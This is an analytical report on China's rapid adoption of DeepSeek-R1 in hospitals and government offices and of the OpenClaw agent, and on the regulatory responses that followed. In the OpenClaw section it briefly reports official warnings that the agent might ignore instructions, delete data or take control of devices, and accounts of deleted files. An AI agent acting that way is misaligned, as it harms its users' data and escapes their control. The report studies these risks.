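Two health experts defended the ban to Global Times. Wang Lixiang, who used to run the emergency department of a military hospital in Beijing, said that untrained people cannot describe their illnesses accurately enough for AI to diagnose them. This is a fair worry, but a doctor working online faces much the same problem. Zhuang Yiqiang, a former secretary of the Chinese Hospital Association, argued that it would be hard to decide who was accountable if AI wrote a prescription and the patient was harmed. His argument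 is stronger because it would apply even to a model that made fewer mistakes than doctors do.

There is also a practical case for the ban. In the simulated consultations run by Si and colleagues, R1 often prescribed an unsuitable medicine alongside the correct one. A system that sent such prescriptions straight to a pharmacy could do a lot of harm.

China later extended the principle to checking prescriptions. In 2026 the national drug regulator issued a compliance guide for online pharmacies, whose sales had passed 80 billion yuan (about $11 billion) the year before. According to Huanqiu, the guide prohibits them from replacing human review of prescriptions with AI. People therefore have to both write and check online prescriptions before pharmacies send out the medicine.

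*医疗机构部署DeepSeek专家共识*, a consensus that two professional societies published on 29 March 2025, gave the most detailed advice for hospital wards. It recommends that hospitals test the model on real data from varied patients and illnesses, and use it clinically only if it meets standards set beforehand. Staff should pass a written and a practical exam before they use it. Once the model is in use, the hospital should regularly compare its diagnoses with a reliable reference, such as a pathology result, and be ready to return to manual work if the system fails.

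Li Dong, a hospital data scientist who helped draft the consensus, called it a milestone, but it has no legal force. The document uses "DeepSeek" as shorthand for advanced AI in general, and so credits DeepSeek with finding tumours and fractures in X-rays and CT scans, which R1 cannot read. A hospital manager who took this literally might buy the wrong system.

### Warnings from March to July 2025

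Apart from the official notices about unprotected Ollama servers, the main security warning in March came from Qi Xiangdong, chairman of Qianxin, the company that counted those servers. Qi also belongs to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets each March alongside the national legislature. He warned that models built into smart cities, industrial control systems and digital government could worsen existing security weaknesses. *AI advance prompting security safeguards* (Ouyang, 2025) reported that a successful attack could interrupt services, halt production and leak data.

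Qi asked policymakers for mandatory security requirements for large language models, regular security checks at companies and a special fund for AI security. All three would probably bring his company business, though its count of open servers suggests the danger was real. Members of the conference can make proposals but cannot pass laws. The government's work report that month encouraged wider use of the models.

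Xi Jinping made a more authoritative call for caution on 25 April, when he chaired a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group. It was the group's first on the subject since 2018. According to Xinhua News Agency's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges". He told officials to speed up work on laws, ethical standards and rules for applying AI, and to build systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

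Most of the speech was about making China stronger in AI. Xi wanted better chips and basic software, more computing centres, and AI education at every stage of schooling. He said that development should be "strongly oriented toward applications" and named government procurement among the policies that could help. The summary gave local officials a clear reason to buy AI, but no instruction to delay installations until the new laws were ready.

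On 25 April, China also issued a national safety standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). The GB/T prefix in its number marks it as recommended. In an introduction to the English translation, the Georgetown research centre CSET doubted that China could enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

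In July, Xi questioned local governments' enthusiasm for AI more directly. At a meeting on urban development in Beijing, he complained that proposals for new projects always involved the same few things, namely AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025).

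Xi was talking about investment, not rebuking the cities that had rushed to install DeepSeek. Bloomberg Law links the remark to worries about falling prices and trade tensions, which can get worse when many provinces build factories for the same products. An office that used R1 to draft letters did not add to that problem. The remark applied more directly to a city building a large computing centre in the hope of attracting AI companies.

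On 18 July the Internet Society of China, an industry association, issued a technical standard for government AI models, *政务大模型通用技术与应用支撑能力要求*. The table compares it with the other cautions of 2025, including the October guidelines.

| Date in 2025 | Issuer | Main point | Legal force | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | Hunan's medical insurance bureau | No automatically generated prescriptions | Official notice repeating binding national rules | Internet hospitals |
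| March | Qi Xiangdong, political adviser | Make security rules for models mandatory | None; a proposal | Policymakers |
| 29 March | Two professional societies | Test the model before clinical use | None; professional advice | Hospitals |
| 25 April | Xi Jinping, at the Politburo | Speed up laws and risk monitoring | Political instruction | Party and government |
| 25 April | National standards authorities | Basic safety of generative AI services | Recommended standard | Service providers |
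| July | Xi Jinping, at a meeting on cities | Not every province needs the same industries | Political signal | Local investment projects |
| 18 July | Internet Society of China | Technical requirements for government models | Voluntary standard | Government models and their suppliers |
| 10 October | Internet regulator and planning agency | How to install and manage models | Guidance | Government departments |

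### The guidelines of 10 October 2025

The most important document for government offices was a set of guidelines from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. Although much of the text uses "shall", the agencies describe it as a "work orientation and basic reference". The guidelines set no penalties of their own, but an office that ignored them could still be breaking other rules they repeat, such as those on state secrets.

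The agencies list 13 uses that departments may try. Some were already common, such as answering the public's questions, drafting documents and sending complaints to the right office. Others are much riskier, and in some of them a mistake could lead to someone losing their liberty or their life. A model could search for legal grounds and suggest how to handle a law enforcement case, recommend how to deploy rescue teams in an emergency, predict market risks, or look for "anomalous behavior" in footage from drones and surveillance cameras.

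In every case the model should have only a "supportive" role. Departments must define how staff may use it and the limits on its use. Futian, in Shenzhen, had made a similar rule a year earlier.

For general tasks such as answering questions and drafting documents, departments should use only models that have been on the market for some time and whose providers have filed them. This closes part of the gap left by the Interim Measures, under which an office drafting letters on its own network was exempt from filing. But the agencies did not explain whether a downloaded copy counts as filed, or whether it still counts after an office has trained it further. For specialised work such as law enforcement, departments may train their own models with expert knowledge and official data.

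An office must display a prominent warning about the model's limits on the screen where people use it, and must label the text it generates. When the public or companies use the service, the office also has to review the content. The agencies offer several ways to do this:

- a person can check the output;
- software can screen it as the model produces it;
- several models can check one another's answers.

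Human review is therefore one of several options, and departments may choose among them according to the task and their technical capabilities. Futian's rule was stricter, because a designated person had to confirm any AI output before it took effect. The looser national wording is understandable for a chatbot, since officials can't read every reply before a resident sees it. It is riskier if an office relies on models to check one another. Two models trained on similar text can easily make the same mistake, and neither will detect a change in the rules if both are using an old document.

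Departments should also thoroughly test a system's answers and functions before launch, and check the data connected to it and its security weaknesses. They should then monitor its accuracy and response times, collect users' opinions, and keep and regularly audit logs of its use. The Cyberspace Administration does not set a minimum accuracy, so a city could launch an assistant that, like Shenzhen's, gets one test question in ten wrong, if it judged that acceptable. The logs could eventually show how many officials use these systems, but departments do not have to publish the logs.

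The rules on secrecy are stricter. Staff must not enter state secrets, work secrets (internal information that is sensitive but not formally classified) or other sensitive information into an unclassified model, and offices should install technical "guardrails" to prevent this. The agencies also warn that harmless pieces of information can become sensitive when combined. A retrieval system makes combining them easier, because it can draw on dozens of documents to answer one question. The duty to protect secrets lasts until the office retires the system, when its servers may still hold years of files.

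### Counties and shared models

The guidelines would change who runs the models. Provinces may install models centrally and share them with the governments below them. Cities should follow their province's plan. Counties and lower levels of government should "in principle" use the models and computing power of the government above them, and should not build or install their own.

If these rules had applied in February 2025, some of the first installations would have gone differently. Longgang, a Shenzhen district with the administrative rank of a county, installed R1 two days before the city did. Under the guidelines, it would normally have waited for Shenzhen's copy. The delay would have been trivial for Longgang, but a poor county in a slow-moving province might have to wait months or years.

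The agencies wanted to avoid wasted equipment and thought scattered installations would create security risks. This seems right for most counties, since a province can afford security specialists and a small county often can't. One installation also needs only one set of tests. But a shared model can spread a mistake further. If a province's copy gives a wrong answer about a new benefits rule, officials in every county that uses it may repeat it. Local document collections would reduce this risk only for questions that the documents answer.

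The guidelines contain no instruction to remove systems that counties had already installed. The phrase "in principle" also leaves room for exceptions, so a district that had invested heavily in its own model could probably argue for keeping it.

### Digital formalism

One passage reads almost like a description of the rush in February. The Cyberspace Administration tells departments to guard against "digital formalism", the official Chinese term for adopting technology for show or in ways that create extra work for staff. It lists the practices to avoid:

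- chasing technological leadership or new concepts blindly;
- building systems that duplicate others or do not work;
- building without first reviewing the need, or without managing the system afterwards;
- forcing staff to use a system, or using it to no effect;
- collecting the same data repeatedly.

Many of the early announcements would have been hard to defend under this list, especially where a city mainly wanted to be first or told officials to use DeepSeek before they had a use for it. The agencies did not name any cities or mention DeepSeek, so we cannot be sure which cases they had in mind. Campaigns against formalism also predate R1, and the passage cites two existing sets of rules on reducing the burden on junior officials.

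The guidelines suggest exploring an arrangement in which companies build and run the systems and governments pay based on usage. This could do more to prevent idle machines than the warning against them, because suppliers would earn nothing from an idle server and so have a good reason to help staff use it. But suppliers would also profit from pointless use, so departments would still need to check whether the extra questions saved any work.

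The same document encourages departments to try AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision than a chatbot, and "embodied" AI such as robots. It also calls for more funding and publicity about successful projects. *New Stage in China's Digital Governance Transformation* (Lin, 2025), a report in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, presented the guidelines as a vision of "smart, secure and people-centered governance". An official who read only that summary could well have seen the guidelines as another reason to adopt AI quickly.

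### Contracts and standards after October

Lawyers soon began turning the guidelines into contract terms that government offices could use. On 26 October 2025 a committee of the Beijing Lawyers Association published *政务领域人工智能技术合作合规指南*, a guide for government bodies and the companies that build AI for them. It drew on the Beijing justice bureau's work on a model for cases in which people challenge official decisions. The guide is voluntary but far more specific than the national guidelines.

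Under the lawyers' guide, both sides should use a model that has passed a security assessment and been filed, and the template contract has a blank for the filing number. The supplier should regularly check the model for backdoors and assign enough staff to monitor its output. Both sides should reassess safety after any major update and report within 24 hours any fault that endangers national security or the public interest. The supplier must return or delete the government's data when the project ends.

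The contract requires an expert review, a trial run and a final inspection before the office accepts the system. This would have been a great improvement on the six-line list in the Guangdong tender that Leiphone described. But the system passes by default if the office does not organise an inspection, or raises no objection within a reasonable time afterwards. A busy department could therefore accept a system that nobody there had examined.

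Work on broader standards continued in January 2026, when the secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee released draft general guidance on the safe use of AI, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则*, for public comment. Its drafters included the health commission's information centre, two state banks, Huawei and Alibaba. Their involvement should help make the guidance practical, though the technology companies have an interest in keeping it light.

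### Targets for more AI

The warning against forcing staff to use AI came less than two months after the government's August 2025 "AI Plus" guideline, which set targets of more than 70% use by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The targets apply to society as a whole, not to individual offices, but a local leader who wants to contribute to the national figure has a good reason to press staff to use AI, whether or not it helps them.

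Health policy contains a similar conflict. The November 2025 plan would put AI diagnostic tools throughout primary care by 2030, including in villages, where clinicians are often least able to catch a model's mistakes. The plan can work safely only if the tools are much better tested than the copies of R1 that hospitals installed in early 2025, or if village clinicians can easily consult a specialist.

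The same officials often pursue both aims. In the October guidelines, the Cyberspace Administration and the planning agency encouraged wider use of AI in government and called for faster work on national standards for it, including ways to judge whether an application is effective. They did not tell departments to wait for those standards.

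## Whether the speed left society time to adapt

OpenAI's 2023 argument for early release depends on four claims: early systems do only limited harm, institutions notice what goes wrong, they correct it before use becomes too widespread to change, and what they learn still applies to stronger models. R1 probably did limited harm in China, though largely because few people relied on it at first. Institutions noticed security problems within weeks but had few ways to detect wrong answers. Some of what they learned was out of date a year later, when people began installing AI agents that act on their own.

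*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability at a given level of spread. Training officials to check R1's answers would count as adaptation, but a safety filter inside R1 would not, because it changes the system. The paper describes a repeating cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it worked.

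### How long each response took

The table counts the days from R1's release on 20 January 2025.

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | 19 | First district government announces that it has installed R1 |
| 10 February | 21 | First leading hospital does the same |
| 25 February | 36 | Hunan repeats the ban on AI-generated prescriptions |
| 28 February | 39 | First study of DeepSeek on medical cases |
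| 1 March | 40 | National vulnerability database warns about Ollama |
| 10 March | 49 | 33 of the top 100 hospitals have announced an installation |
| 29 March | 68 | Two professional societies publish advice for hospitals |
| 10 October | 263 | National guidelines for government offices |

Adoption came before every official response, but the delay varied widely. Professional advice for hospitals came 47 days after the first leading hospital installed R1, while national guidelines for government offices came 244 days after Longgang's announcement.

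The fastest responses dealt with familiar problems. Hunan's insurance bureau could act on day 36 because it was repeating a rule from 2022. The Ollama entry on day 40 dealt with a missing password, a well-known type of security fault. The October guidelines took far longer, probably because two national agencies had to settle new questions, such as whether a county should run its own model.

Hunan's ban therefore owed little to the time available after R1's release. Bernardi and colleagues call such advance preparation proactive adaptation, as opposed to reacting once harm appears. The example suggests that a sensible general rule can protect people from models built after it was written.

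Whether 263 days is slow depends on how quickly AI changes. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would grow about fivefold in 263 days.

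METR published that pace in November 2026, so it may overstate progress in 2025. But time horizons grew from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours by November 2026, doubling roughly every four months. Even at this slower rate, they would double twice in 263 days. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and a model that writes longer programs is not necessarily better at reading a patient's notes. Still, anyone who began writing rules for R1 in February 2025 was likely to finish them after considerably stronger models had appeared.

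### How much harm R1 did

R1 could only write text, so a person usually had to act on its answer before it could affect a patient or resident. No lawsuits or harmed residents are known. This is only weak evidence that the model was safe, but it suggests that obvious accidents were not widespread.

OpenAI reasoned that mistakes with a weaker system do less harm than mistakes with a stronger one. This seems right for deliberate misuse, since a more capable model can give a criminal more help. It is much less clear for mistakes in a clinic, where a weaker model could easily be more dangerous because it gets more answers wrong. R1 often prescribed unsuitable medicines in simulated consultations, and a better model would presumably do so less often.

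The harm also depends on where people use the model. Bernardi and colleagues trace a chain from the development of a capability, through its spread and use, to an initial harm and then its wider impact. The same copy of R1 could format a memo in one department and suggest a diagnosis in another. Leading hospitals named diagnosis more often than any other purpose, so they did not start with the uses where mistakes would do the least harm. OpenAI's argument is much stronger if somebody holds back the risky uses at first, but DeepSeek's licence left that decision to each hospital.

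Low use was probably the main reason the harm was limited. Many machines sat idle, and most surveyed medical staff had never used DeepSeek for clinical records. Institutions bought the systems hoping staff would come to rely on them, and as that happens, low use will no longer limit the harm.

### Which problems institutions noticed

People noticed problems quickly when they could see them from outside. Qianxin could count unprotected servers by scanning the internet, without asking their owners. The industry ministry's platform could find fake DeepSeek installers in the same way. Both kinds of evidence were public by early March.

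Wrong answers are much harder to see, because only the hospital or office that runs the model can compare its answers with what turned out to be true. In early 2025, few seem to have done so systematically. Outside researchers found many of the errors that came to light, often several months after the hospitals had installed the model.

Bernardi and colleagues expected this sort of difficulty. They point out that AI often contributes to harm in a far more indirect and diffuse way than smoking contributes to disease. They recommend that governments set up incident reporting systems, and suggest requiring companies that deploy advanced AI to report how much people use it. Usage reporting would not have helped much in China's hospitals, because DeepSeek has no usage data from copies that run on other people's servers, so the hospitals would have had to collect it themselves.

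Some medical experts doubted that hospitals knew how to use the models safely. Wong Tien Yin, one of the doctors behind the JAMA warning, told The Wire China that nobody had clearly defined how to train, evaluate, test and monitor a model in healthcare. Winnie Yip, a health policy professor at Harvard, said it was unclear whether anyone had verified the makers' claims about their products, which "worries me tremendously".

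### Whether corrections came in time

People may recognize a danger without acting on it. Bernardi and colleagues point out that measures against smoking came decades after most people understood the harm. By that standard, China was quick to issue national guidelines eight and a half months after R1's release.

The October guidelines seem to have come early enough to influence most government use. Offices had bought equipment and signed contracts, but many were still working out what to do with the model. They could also change models cheaply, as carmakers did when they moved towards Qwen and Doubao. A city could therefore follow the guidelines without undoing years of work.

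In the surveys by Zhou and colleagues, critical-care doctors' use of generative AI rose sharply in a year, but the share with any training in it barely changed. Training doctors is one of the most obvious ways for a hospital to adapt, and these results suggest that hospitals added almost none. The surveys covered different doctors, but a large increase in training would probably still have shown up.

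Doctors may have learned some caution about AI without formal training. Fewer doctors in the later survey would trust AI over their own judgement, but more would trust it when they had not yet formed a judgement. This could become a problem for junior doctors, who need practice in forming their own.

Bernardi and colleagues warn of risks that do permanent damage if left unchecked for even a short time, such as mass unemployment that leads to instability. A leak of medical records is a smaller but clearer example. A hospital can put a password on an open server in minutes, but it cannot get back records that a stranger has already copied. For this kind of harm, even the 40 days before the Ollama warning could be too long.

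### OpenClaw in early 2026

OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread through China about a year after R1, is a second test of whether society had time to adapt. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger built it and released its code for anyone to use. *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* dates its first appearance to November 2025. Chinese users called running it "raising a lobster", after its red lobster logo.

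OpenClaw is a program that runs on the user's computer and connects to a separate language model, as China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) explains. The model breaks a request into smaller tasks and chooses the next action. OpenClaw carries out that action, for example by opening a web page or changing a file, and returns the result so that the model can choose again. It can keep working while the user is away. With technical guidance, someone with no technical background could install it in under an hour.

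The craze reached far more ordinary people than the DeepSeek installations had. One afternoon in March, nearly 1,000 people, including students and retirees, queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen for help installing the software, according to Fortune (2026). China Briefing attributes the rapid spread mainly to cheap access to models, competition between cloud companies and official support for AI.

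Futian and Longgang, two Shenzhen districts that had adopted DeepSeek early, were again among the keenest. On the weekend of 7–8 March, Futian launched a second version of its "AI employees" based on a local adaptation of OpenClaw. Longgang announced free installation services and subsidies for communities of one-person companies. On 9 March, a high-tech zone in Wuxi published a draft plan offering individual recipients up to 5 million yuan (about $727,000) in support. These details come from China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026).

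National authorities, by contrast, were already moving to restrict OpenClaw. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources, government agencies, state-owned companies and the largest banks had received notices by 11 March against installing it on office devices. Some had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. Certain employees could not install it even on personal phones that used their employer's network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026).

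The national computer emergency centre also issued a public warning, according to Heise's *AI bot hype in China*. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines and that the central bank warned separately about AI in finance.

On 13 March a cybersecurity centre under the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued its own alert. *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the centre found OpenClaw by default accepted connections from any outside address and did not require a login for remote access. It could also store chat records and the keys to other services as readable text. The centre warned that an agent might ignore instructions, delete data or take control of a device. China Daily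 published an admiring article about Futian's new system the same day.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 20 January 2025 | November 2025 |
| First known use by a Shenzhen district | 8 February 2025 | 7–8 March 2026 |
| Official security warning | 1 March 2025, about Ollama | By 11 March 2026 |
| National instructions on office use | 10 October 2025 | By 11 March 2026 |

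Whether caution came sooner for OpenClaw depends on the starting point. The March security warnings came three and a half to four and a half months after its first release, slower than the 40 days for Ollama, though there may have been earlier warnings. But few people in China were using OpenClaw when it was released in November. The instructions to offices came within days of its first known use by a Shenzhen district, compared with 244 days for R1. A notice against installing a program is also much easier to write than guidelines on how to use one well.

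The authorities seem to have become quicker to protect government offices. They told some staff to report existing installations, which the October guidelines had not required for DeepSeek. It is hard to know whether they learned this from R1. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China’s AI Commitment* attributes the regulators' response to a backlash from "lobster victims", so they may just have been reacting to complaints. An agent that can delete a bank's files would also have alarmed any regulator, even without the experience of 2025.

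Ordinary users and developers were evidently still leaving servers open to the internet. The police ministry's centre counted more than 200,000 active OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet worldwide, about 23,000 of them in China. A year earlier, Qianxin's scan had found 8,971 Ollama servers. The counts cover different software and used different methods, so they do not show how much the problem grew. OpenClaw accepted outside connections by default, whereas Ollama accepted only local ones until somebody changed the settings.

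Futian's record is mixed. It ran its version of DeepSeek on the government's own network. For changes to health permits, the system reviewed seven types of document and gave staff an opinion to consider, in line with the district's rule that AI may assist but not decide. The company that built the system vouched for its security, but no independent test seems to be public. Futian also returned to publicizing successes early. Less than a week after the launch, China Daily reported that a permit review that used to take up to a full working day now took minutes.

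The main safeguard of 2025 was to have a person read each answer before it took effect. This works poorly for an agent. R1's bad advice had no effect until somebody followed it, but OpenClaw could delete a file while its owner was asleep. Taipei Times (2026) reported that by early April, people who had made money installing OpenClaw were charging to remove it or to recover deleted files. The police ministry's centre therefore recommended limits on what the agent may do, such as a list of approved commands. The older advice on passwords and private networks for DeepSeek applied equally to OpenClaw.

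The craze continued despite official warnings. Tencent held another installation event in Shenzhen on 21 March, more than a week after the notices. In September, Capelouto (2026) reported in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* that interest had faded, mainly because OpenClaw was difficult to set up and the models behind it were expensive to run. By then the United States had more installations than China.

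### The argument that adoption outran testing

The simplest objection to OpenAI's claim is that institutions did not use the time they had. Many leading hospitals installed R1 before professional societies advised testing it first. If those hospitals, with their specialists and money, did not test the model properly, a county clinic is unlikely to do better.

Zeng and colleagues used the phrase "too fast, too soon" in their JAMA commentary about patient safety. The phrase also fits this objection, but they did not discuss whether AI companies should release models in steps.

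The objection has some support from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who generally think that AI spreads slowly. In a 2025 guide to their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with the early internet. Computers were expensive and connections were slow, so people had years to get used to the internet before they had to make decisions about it. New AI capabilities, by contrast, reach everyone at once, and people constantly hear that they will fall behind if they don't use them. Chinese hospital managers were in much the same position in February 2025.

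A defender of early release can answer that OpenAI never promised testing before use. OpenAI argued that people learn from contact with a technology, including from mistakes, which is a different policy from requiring tests first, as countries do for new medicines. R1's release also did not force any hospital to install it within three weeks. Hospitals chose to hurry because they did not want to seem behind the times, and a hospital that waited six months would have had the same model and far more evidence.

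This answer is fair to DeepSeek but gives less support to OpenAI's claim, which is about how societies behave. If a famous release predictably sets off a race to announce adoption, institutions will spend much of the extra time competing with one another. A release by any company could set off the same race.

### The argument that slow use left time

Jeffrey Ding's account of idle machines suggests that the authorities had much longer to respond than the announcement dates imply. Announcements spread in weeks, but deep use spread more slowly. Ding himself did not make this argument about safety. He was writing in ChinAI to correct exaggerated reports of China's progress, and he treated the slow uptake mainly as a disappointment.

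Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion", because diffusion depends on how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. About 12% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because AI's benefits and harms arise when people use it, there are many chances to shape the outcome after a model is released.

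They also expect malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation to restrain careless doctors. Chinese hospitals had versions of all three, but Wang and Zhou had difficulty applying the law to DeepSeek, which suggests that these restraints were weaker for a general chatbot than for a registered medical device.

The argument works fairly well for office work but poorly for security, because a server with no password is just as exposed when it is idle as when it is busy. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a similar limit in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that an attacker doesn't need to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology.

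Slow official use can also hide fast unofficial use. While hospitals waited for software to run on their own machines, many doctors may have been consulting public apps. An authority that watched only the hospital installations would have thought it had more time to adapt than it did. The flat figures for training also suggest that many institutions did little with the time they had.

### The argument that officials learned by using AI

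China has long let localities try a policy before the central government writes national rules. The Wire China describes local experiments with hospital AI as part of this tradition. Ruby Wang, a doctor who runs a health consultancy, calls the country "a kind of live experimental lab for health AI". On this view, the spread of DeepSeek in early 2025 was a way of adapting, and the disorder was a necessary part of finding out what worked.

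The October guidelines fit this account quite well. Their warnings about digital formalism describe problems that officials could have seen in the preceding months, and their rule that AI may only assist resembles one that Futian had already tried. If the agencies had written detailed guidelines in January 2025, they would probably not have foreseen that counties would buy machines they could not maintain.

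According to the Carnegie Endowment, China's internet regulator had already gained direct experience of AI companies and their products through its rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which took effect in 2022 and 2023. Its officials learned which information was useful and which interventions were technically possible. They later adapted the registration system from those rules for generative AI.

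But those earlier rules required companies to give the regulator information. A hospital or office that ran R1 internally had no similar duty, so it probably didn't share much of what it learned. A useful trial also needs a comparison, a record of failures and a decision about whether to continue. When dozens of cities install the same model in the same month and then publish only their successes, they provide little of this.

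No published account seems to link any part of the guidelines to a particular city's experience. The agencies may have studied the early installations in private, but they could have written similar guidelines from general knowledge of how Chinese officials buy technology, since wasteful digital projects were a familiar problem long before R1.

### The argument that open weights changed the test

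OpenAI's proposal assumed that a developer can watch what happens after each release and change course if necessary. DeepSeek could not monitor or control the copies it had given away, so China's experience may be better evidence about open-weight release than about gradual release.

Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a company gradually makes a system more widely available, because it gives society more time to adapt. If DeepSeek had kept the weights private and released its model in stages, it could have begun with ten hospitals and waited for their results. It could also have corrected a fault for all of them at once.

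Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, describes another source of time to adapt in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She calls it the "adaptation buffer", the period between when people can foresee a dangerous capability and when it is widely available. The most advanced models are often private at first, and open equivalents follow months or years later. She wants governments to use that gap to strengthen their defences, because the cost of reproducing a capability falls so fast that nobody can keep it scarce for long.

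OpenAI argues that people start to adapt to a model when they get access to it, while Toner argues that defenders should do as much as they can before everyone has it. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, about four months before R1 matched it on many tests. Chinese institutions could have used those months to prepare for a free model of similar ability, but they struggled to get access to o1, and few people expected a Chinese company to catch up so soon.

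Her argument applies only loosely to DeepSeek in hospitals. It concerns people who use AI to do deliberate harm, such as hackers and terrorists, and she explicitly leaves out the risk of losing control of AI systems. She also warns that very fast progress could make the buffers too short to help.

Open weights probably don't deserve all the blame for what went wrong. Hospitals could have rushed just as quickly to a closed model on a Chinese cloud, and managers who wanted publicity would have had the same motive. Local copies also have an advantage for testing, because a hospital's own copy of R1 stays the same until the hospital changes it, while a company can update a closed service the day after the hospital finishes its tests.

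A society cannot count on every developer to release its models in stages. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so one company's caution gives society a few extra months at most. They would use that time to build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, especially in hospitals, schools and small government agencies with weak defences. Bernardi and colleagues similarly argue that better adaptation would let societies get more of the benefits of open models with less harm.

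Chinese regulators followed this approach with OpenClaw. They could not recall a program whose code anyone could copy, so they concentrated on the offices and banks where it could do the most damage.
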